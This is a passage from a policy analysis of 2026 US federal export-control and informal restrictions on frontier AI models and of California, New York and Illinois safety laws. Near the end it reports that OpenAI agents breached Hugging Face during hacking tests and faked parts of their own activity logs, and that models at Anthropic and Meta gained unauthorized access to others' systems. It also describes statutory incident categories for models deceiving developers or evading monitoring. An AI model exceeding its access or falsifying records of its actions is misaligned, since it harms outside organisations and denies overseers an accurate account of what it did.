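The developer and the student come under different parts of the rules. The government can call an answer sent to the developer in Toronto an ordinary export because it leaves the United States. The student's answer may never leave Massachusetts, so the government has to show that the answer released technology, which the law would treat as an export to France. If the student had since become a permanent resident of Canada, the release would count as an export to Canada, according to the text of the rules reproduced by CustomsMobile.

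The deemed-export rule would not apply to the engineer if they had a green card, and it also exempts "protected individuals", who include many refugees, according to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*. Moving abroad could change the Ohio user's position, because Lutnick's letter, as quoted by News Times, covered exports to "any destination worldwide" as well as to any foreign person. Under the letter, an American working in Toronto would have been in much the same position as the Canadian developer.

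On June 12 all four lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart quickly enough. Only a control on any use of the model comes close to explaining that result, but it has the weakest basis in the text.

### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

Five months before the order, the House voted for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Foreign companies and individuals would need BIS's permission to use controlled items through a cloud network or similar system, according to Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026). Congress Docket's summary, *Remote Access Security Act*, describes this as broadening the export control system.

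Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. If using a controlled item over the internet already counted as an export, the House would have had little reason to add remote access to the statute.

The inference is reasonable but not strong, because a House vote in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018. Legislators also sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency might already have, and courts are often reluctant to draw conclusions from bills that never became law. BIS's cloud opinions are better evidence because they show how the agency read its rules when it was not considering a particular model.

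The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to its Banking Committee, which also has a companion bill from Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, listed as S. 3519 in WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House bill was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. It will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

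Even if the bill became law, BIS would still have to decide which models to control. If a model needed no license, remote use of it would remain unrestricted.

### Other powers the government could have used

BIS could have put the models on the Commerce Control List. Mayer Brown suggests the 0Y521 series, which BIS uses to classify items temporarily while it decides on a permanent category. BIS had already used the series for AI in January 2020, when it controlled software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite and aerial images. A listing would have been public and applied to every developer with a comparable model, which would have addressed much of the complaint that officials had singled out Anthropic.

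To write such a rule, BIS would have to say what makes a model dangerous enough to control. Hoefer describes two options: control any model with a sensitive ability, or control only models that give an adversary something it cannot get elsewhere. Anthropic's defense in June, that weaker public models could find the same flaws, depended on the narrower approach. The broader approach is easier to administer, but it could eventually cover nearly every frontier model.

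On June 12, BIS could still have enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's category for model weights, because the rule was not formally rescinded until the November 2026 rule. The Harvard Law Review had considered a listing unlikely on the ground that BIS had already rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. A listing determines only which item BIS controls, so officials would still have to show that someone who uses the item remotely has received an export.

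A power that does not depend on an export is better suited to controlling remote use. ECRA directs the President to control what Americans do to support foreign military intelligence services and certain weapons programs, and BIS put this into the EAR in 2021. In its 2009 cloud opinion, the bureau had already warned that a service outside the export rules could still violate the older restrictions on helping missile, chemical or biological weapons programs. Under these rules, BIS could forbid Anthropic to serve the GRU, whether or not a model's answer counts as an export. It could not use the same power to cut off a law firm's programmers in Canada without some link to one of those activities.

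The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers a wider range of dealings. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the President can block transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury Department already uses this law to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal courts relied on that exemption to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. A model's answers also look like information. The government might reply that the exemption protects only material that already exists, while a model writes each answer on request. That argument has some merit, but the government would be defending a new and uncertain theory under a different statute.

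Officials could also have considered using Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019 to protect US information technology supply chains. The Harvard Law Review finds it a poor fit because the order covers technology coming into the United States from foreign adversaries. Fable 5 was an American product going out, mostly to people in friendly countries. The order also rests on IEEPA, so the exemption for informational materials would be an obstacle too.

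### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

The only known lawsuit against the June 12 order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech. The San Jose company builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, like the Toronto developer above. Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

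Legion argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's authority under ECRA and the EAR. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The second claim was weaker, because the exemption for such materials is in IEEPA, which Lutnick had not used.

Anthropic, which was negotiating with the department at the time, did not join the case. It told reporters it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership". A company that needs officials to restore its product has good reasons not to sue them, so smaller customers may have to bring the legal challenge.

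One week after Legion sued, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. In his letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote only that a license was "no longer required" and did not concede that access had never been an export. Legion dropped the suit once the models were available again, so no judge ruled on its arguments.

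Legion could have tried to continue the case, since courts can still hear a challenge after the government stops the disputed conduct if it could easily resume it. Lutnick had written on June 26 that he could "reevaluate and adjust" the license requirements if circumstances changed (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). But Legion had its tools back, and continuing would have meant more litigation costs. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)).

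### How far a court could review the order

Legion would have faced a serious obstacle even if the case had gone ahead. People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary, lacks evidence or was made without required public notice. Section 4821 of ECRA exempts export control decisions from most of the APA, including its provisions on court review. A judge could not cancel the June 12 order simply because Lutnick gave thin reasons or reacted out of proportion to the danger.

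In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the Ninth Circuit said that a similar exemption in an earlier export law still let courts hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded the power Congress gave them. A free-speech challenge could therefore go ahead, as could an argument that using a model is not an export.

Claims that officials exceeded their legal power must meet a demanding standard, however. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged the Commerce Department's decision to put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. The D.C. Circuit, whose rulings would have bound the judge in Legion's case, said the company had to show that officials had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. The company failed to get the listing suspended.

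Legion's claims look weaker under that test than they would in an ordinary dispute about what a law means. The claim that access is not an export is persuasive, but ECRA defines an export to include sending an item out of the country "in any manner". A judge might find the government's reading wrong without finding it plainly wrong. The claim about section 4817 suits the test better in some ways, because Congress wrote the identification process as a requirement. But if the judge accepted section 744.22 as a separate basis for the order, winning on section 4817 would not have been enough.

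The argument is strongest for people inside the United States. For them, ECRA counts only a release or transfer of technology or source code as an export, and the French student in Boston received neither the weights nor the code. A judge might therefore have struck down the order for users in the country but left it in force for users abroad.

Much may depend on the court, as the Pentagon cases show. In August, a California judge ruled for Anthropic and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Those cases involved procurement laws, which have their own rules on court review, so neither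 decision settles how a judge would treat an export order.

A developer could also ignore an is-informed letter and defend itself if the government prosecuted. The court would have to decide whether an export had taken place, and it could resolve doubts about the law's meaning in the defendant's favor. But a willful violation of ECRA carries up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would take that risk to get a ruling on whether a chatbot's answer counts as an export.

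## GPT-5.6 and restriction by request

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, and the company agreed. OpenAI never received an is-informed letter. For 13 days, only a small group of partners could use the model. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

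### The request and the preview

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request while officials were still writing the review framework. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before Anthropic withdrew its models on June 12, and had let officials preview what GPT-5.6 could do.

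Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on Wednesday, June 24. Axios' source says Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Techopedia, relaying other reports, says Lutnick warned Altman against releasing it publicly without prior approval. That would make approval a condition of release, whereas Axios' account might only describe a concern.

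The same day, Altman told employees that the government had asked for a staggered release. He called it the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. In a memo, he added that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider launch a couple of weeks later.

The preview opened on June 26 with three versions of the model: Sol, the most powerful; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the limit on access a "short-term step" taken at the government's request. The company did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

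OpenAI also gave its own reason, writing that it had chosen "a phased release" partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. But Altman began his post on X, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, with "Bad news" and said that the company had been planning an open launch. The limited preview was therefore the government's idea, whether or not OpenAI later agreed with it.

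Officials had some basis for concern. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview with only a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working one on its own. OpenAI ran or reported these tests itself, but it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the danger to a government deciding whether to object. It is less clear why the preview also had to cover Luna, though OpenAI reported strong gains in hacking ability for all three versions when they had more time to reason.

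### Who approved the partners and the launch

Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear customers before they could use GPT-5.6. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The 28 withheld messages clearing trusted partners give some support to Roytburg and Nolan's account, because the earliest dates from the day before the preview. Some of the messages may concern Mythos 5, since Lutnick approved a list of its users that same week.

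During the preview, the Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, examined the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with U.S. officials (Smillie, 2026). He also described an approval process involving Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, according to Quartz (2026).

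A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This was correct as a statement of law, but it fits poorly with what Lutnick reportedly wanted from Altman and with Lutnick's public statement a week earlier that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* noted that no US authority had publicly confirmed an approval.

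### How the request differed from the June 12 order

| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | License requirement with civil and criminal penalties | None |
| Notice | A 90-minute demand, then an order that took effect at once | Talks that began at least two weeks before the launch |
| Who was affected | Everyone already using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Customers waiting for a new model |
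| Ways to challenge it | A license application, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds | No formal decision to appeal |
| Time until general access | Nearly three weeks for Fable 5 | 13 days from the start of the preview |

The request disrupted customers much less than the June 12 order. Nobody had built a product on GPT-5.6 yet, so no customer was in the position of Legion LegalTech, the legal software company that sued over the order.

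The request was also harder to contest than the June 12 letter. Courts generally review final agency decisions that have legal consequences, and a request has none. OpenAI could decline, but it could not ask a judge to declare that declining was safe. A hospital or security company that officials kept off the partner list had even weaker grounds for a challenge, because on paper OpenAI had chosen other customers. The letter was at least in writing, so once Bloomberg printed it, lawyers could compare Lutnick's reasoning with the statute he cited.

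### Releases from July to December

Fortune (2026) reports that companies that attended the White House meeting in August agreed to the proposed framework. Later that month, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told a conference, "We want access to all the models," but did not say which companies were taking part, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Outsiders therefore depend largely on what developers choose to announce.

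Google announced on October 28 that it was taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release testing with Gemini 4 Carbon (TrustList, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). It gave the model first to a group of cyber defenders. It promised to widen access through its Fairwind Program for trusted partners and to give everyone else the model "as soon as possible". On November 10 Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The limited stage had lasted 13 days, the same as OpenAI's.

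Nobody has reported that the government asked Google to hold Carbon back. Google had already limited access to another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, on July 21, before the framework existed. That model is meant for finding software flaws, and in one test on the JavaScript engine V8 it found 55 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 47 for the ordinary version. Two Google managers called the restriction "an intentional approach" that would give defenders a head start (Quartz, 2026). Google designed Carbon partly for cyber defense too, so the same reasoning could explain its limited launch.

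However, Carbon reached its users in the sequence Executive Order 14409 describes, with government testing and trusted partners before the public. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It* (Park, 2026) also reports Ars Technica's view that Carbon was only a slight improvement on Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had announced two weeks earlier and already opened to developers. If that is right, Carbon's extra danger was an odd reason to withhold it from developers. But by Google's own figures, Carbon succeeded at writing secure code twice as often as Argon, which suggests a larger improvement.

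| Model | Limited access in 2026 | Who decided, on the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From April | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | From June 12; Fable 5 returned July 1 | The Commerce Department, by order |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 to July 9 | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | From July 21 | Google |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 to November 10 | Google; any federal influence is unknown |

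There may be other cases that nobody has announced. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He says the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could account for the models it pulled back. A rejected model would be something new, but VandeHei does not name one, say who told him, or explain what a rejection involves.

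### The NSA and cryptography research

Another government request reportedly concerned research findings rather than the release of a model. On December 3, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The agency had made the request weeks earlier, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

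VandeHei also includes Google, to a lesser extent. He reports that the companies had told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. It was unclear whether every company had paused.

The two companies responded on December 5 with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers,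 and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

The companies announced no pause and did not mention being asked for one. They did cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like a polite objection. On December 8 the NSA contested the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so what the agency asked for remains in dispute.

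A research pause could still affect releases indirectly. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do. If they stopped testing, they would know less about a model when they released it.

A compulsory pause would also face a stronger free-speech challenge than a delayed launch, because mathematical papers are plainly expression. Even in the Bernstein case, the State Department gave up its claim over the academic paper.

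### The case for calling it licensing

On the day OpenAI opened its preview, the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank, described Executive Order 14409 as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026). It cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 and then the limits on GPT-5.6. Its main objection was that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. The foundation wrote that the administration itself did not seem to know which safeguards would make it comfortable with a broad release.

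The journalist Timothy B. Lee reached a similar conclusion three days later in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. People had been asking since June 12 whether the administration was singling out Anthropic or setting a policy for the whole industry, and Lee (2026) thought the request to OpenAI showed that the policy was industry-wide. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected similar treatment for every model with hacking abilities at the level of Mythos. He wrote in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that the White House would decide "ad hoc" what companies could release, to whom and when.

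Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, developed the argument most fully. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that officials now act as a licensing agency would by setting the standards, choosing who gets early access and influencing the launch date. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, so he considers OpenAI's agreement voluntary "in name only".

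Conner thinks the government should have some power to act. He allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he objects to a president holding this power alone and in secret. He says officials could, for example, give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other, or delay a company while its competitor launched. He does not claim that either has happened.

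### How well the argument holds up

The White House's main reply relies on the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing, which does not affect the Commerce Department's export powers. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. This is a good reason to doubt that a formal system exists, but it is less reassuring to developers in practice, because the government needs no statute to make a request and a court would have little to block.

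A better reply is that the request carried no penalty for refusing. A license permits something that would otherwise be illegal, but OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. It had also begun cooperating before the June 12 order, so fear of export controls cannot explain all of its behavior. A company that sells to the government and wants to keep its trust has ordinary reasons to accept a two-week delay.

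By the time of the preview, however, Altman knew what had happened to a competitor that did not agree to withdraw its model. The official who had signed the order against that competitor was now asking him whether the government had approved GPT-5.6. In July the head of BIS reminded Congress that the bureau had "tools" for companies that did not follow the process. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that developers can decline to join the voluntary program but can't refuse to have a model labeled as covered, a decision the NSA makes alone (quoted in Breaking Defense (2026)).

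Free-speech cases can help distinguish a request from a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books wrote to distributors about titles it considered objectionable and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), which concerned a New York regulator's pressure on insurers, the Court said it was useful to consider how officials worded their message, whether they had regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether officials mentioned consequences. Lutnick had regulatory power and had just used it, and OpenAI complied while objecting. His exact words to Altman are in dispute. The same questions are useful outside court, but because these cases protect speech, they would help OpenAI in court only if releasing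 a model counts as speech.

On this evidence, GPT-5.6 went through something close to a permission requirement. The claim that a licensing system exists is weaker, because a system would treat similar models alike under a settled procedure, and the Foundation for American Innovation itself complained that nobody could identify one in June. The framework may since have established one, but Carbon is the only later release known to have gone through the federal process, and Google might have staged it the same way without being asked. Anthropic had likewise limited Mythos Preview voluntarily in April, before the June executive order.

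### Evidence that would settle the question

The clearest test of whether the process is voluntary would be for a developer to decline a request and launch anyway. If officials did nothing, the White House could reasonably call the process voluntary, but an export order a few days later would largely prove Conner's case. No developer is publicly known to have done this since June, which could mean that companies are afraid to refuse or that they find the requests reasonable.

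Documents could resolve much of this sooner. The text of the framework would show what happens when reviewers object to a model. The 28 messages about trusted partners would show whether officials turned anyone down and whether the laboratories treated the officials' answers as final. A written record of Lutnick's conversation with Altman would show whether he mentioned export controls.

It would also help to know developers' original launch dates, since without them no one can tell whether a release was delayed. Altman disclosed the original date for GPT-5.6, but Google gave no earlier date for Carbon. CAISI's test results would show whether a delay followed from a dangerous finding or from something else. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing those results.

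## What California, New York and Illinois require before and after a release

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier AI developers through published statutes, while federal officials restricted the same developers' models in 2026 through letters, requests and an unpublished framework. None of the three states lets its officials reject a model before its release.

### California's SB 53

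Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

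Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

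SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework covers ten topics, including the capabilities the developer considers dangerous, the safeguards it applies to them, its protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards and can change them later, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

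Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Giving someone a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. Large developers also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

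Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the same office:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not apply during a test designed to elicit such behavior.

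The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 forbids retaliation against "covered employees", meaning staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

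Only the attorney general can sue over SB 53's publishing and reporting duties, for up to $1 million per violation. Only large developers face this penalty, although smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents. The law does not require an audit.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

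The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53, defines a reportable incident the same way and requires the same transparency report. The safety framework covers the same ten topics, but a company must describe "in detail" how it handles each one.

New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, to administer the law. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must register with the office by filing a disclosure statement, renew the statement every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs.

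The act has no whistleblower section, so employees have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law. It does not require audits either.

### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. He said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", the Daily Herald reported. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but does not require large developers to have a safety framework until January 1, 2028. Its thresholds, framework topics and definition of an incident again match California's. Large developers must publish the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format.

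Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's framework, transparency and disclosure rules. The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

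SB 315 protects covered employees much as SB 53 does. It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who in good faith reports a violation of the new law.

### Deadlines, audits and other differences

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
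| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | For risk staff | None in the act | For risk staff, with wider protection for reporting violations |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
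| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The deadlines for reporting incidents differ in both length and starting point. Suppose a developer sees signs on March 1 that a model is disabling its own monitoring, and confirms this on March 10. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which could be March 1. In California, the 15 days start when the company "discovers" the incident, a word SB 53 does not define. If the New York period starts on March 1 and the California period on March 10, New York's report would be due by March 4 and California's by March 25.

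An early report lets officials act while an incident is ongoing, but it may contain mistakes. All three laws let developers amend a report later, which removes much of the reason for a longer deadline.

The Illinois audit addresses a weakness in the other two laws, which leave outsiders to judge a company mainly by documents it wrote itself. But the auditor checks compliance, not whether the model is safe, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and the ban on financial ties does not stop an auditor from being lenient in the hope of being hired again.

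### Can a state stop a release?

None of the three laws requires a developer to get state approval before releasing a model. The developer can publish its transparency report at launch, so officials may not read the risk summary until customers already have the model. The laws set no waiting period and no procedure for officials to object.

New York and Illinois come closest to setting a precondition for release, through registration. From January 1, 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but does not describe what a model can do. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A state might also ask a court to halt an unregistered company's operations under its general laws against illegal business conduct, but the company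 could resolve this by filing the statement. New York's office could ask for more information by rule, though turning registration into an approval process would probably take new legislation.

A company's own framework can restrict a release more than these provisions do. If the company promises certain safeguards for a dangerous model in its framework, releasing the model without them breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty afterward.

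However, a company can avoid this risk by promising less. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger thresholds. Nothing shows that SB 53 caused these changes, but the law does not prevent them either.

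### What SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have done

California legislators had already passed a stricter bill in 2024. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or similarly severe harm. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce this ban. Developers would also have needed yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. They would have first judged the risk themselves, without needing state approval, and a court could have overruled their judgment.

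OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and in his veto message he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

That reason fits poorly with Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53, which also covers only models above a very high computing threshold. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mainly in demanding much less of developers, so industry opposition explains the change better. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. A California State Assembly committee analysis from July 2025 noted that the new bill would not require developers to keep the ability to shut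 down a model. The bill still required annual audits then, with a delay to let an auditing industry develop, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

New York made a similar retreat within a single bill. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed the attorney general to seek court orders and penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendments removed the ban on deployment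 and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that an early version of the RAISE Act also required audits, which met fierce opposition. It compares state bills and finds that stricter proposals failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. It also finds that no newer bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan brought back the kill switch.

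Dropping the ban on releases that posed an "unreasonable risk" left the states with no standard of their own for when a model is too dangerous to release. The objection to the ban was reasonable, because such risk is hard to measure before a model reaches users, and a developer could have misjudged it in good faith.

### SB 53's first year

The largest developers already had safety frameworks when SB 53 took effect, and the Legislature acknowledged this in the law's findings. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. It is harder to tell whether companies follow these frameworks. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

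In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation, Fortune (2026) reported. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. The dispute shows that compliance can depend on wording that the company wrote and can revise. No penalty under SB 53 has become public.

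California has not published any count of incidents. It keeps individual reports confidential, but from January 1, 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary without company names.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July was the most serious test of the reporting rule. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned of OpenAI's role only because the company disclosed it. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures that models at Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

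Snow's conclusion about the Hugging Face breach is open to question. No one reported injuries or anything close to $1 billion in damage, so the only category that could apply was a model deceiving its developer. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, although KQED writes that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. After Snow spoke, METR published its finding that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. There is a good argument that this was reportable deception, but the state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

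The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would not solve this problem, because both states use California's definition. If New York and Illinois officials read it as Snow did, a similar breach in 2027 would not be reportable in any of the three states.

State attorneys general have turned to older laws instead. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach. He said he was watching whether AI companies comply with state laws. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, lists consumer protection, privacy and data security law among these laws, but does not list SB 53.

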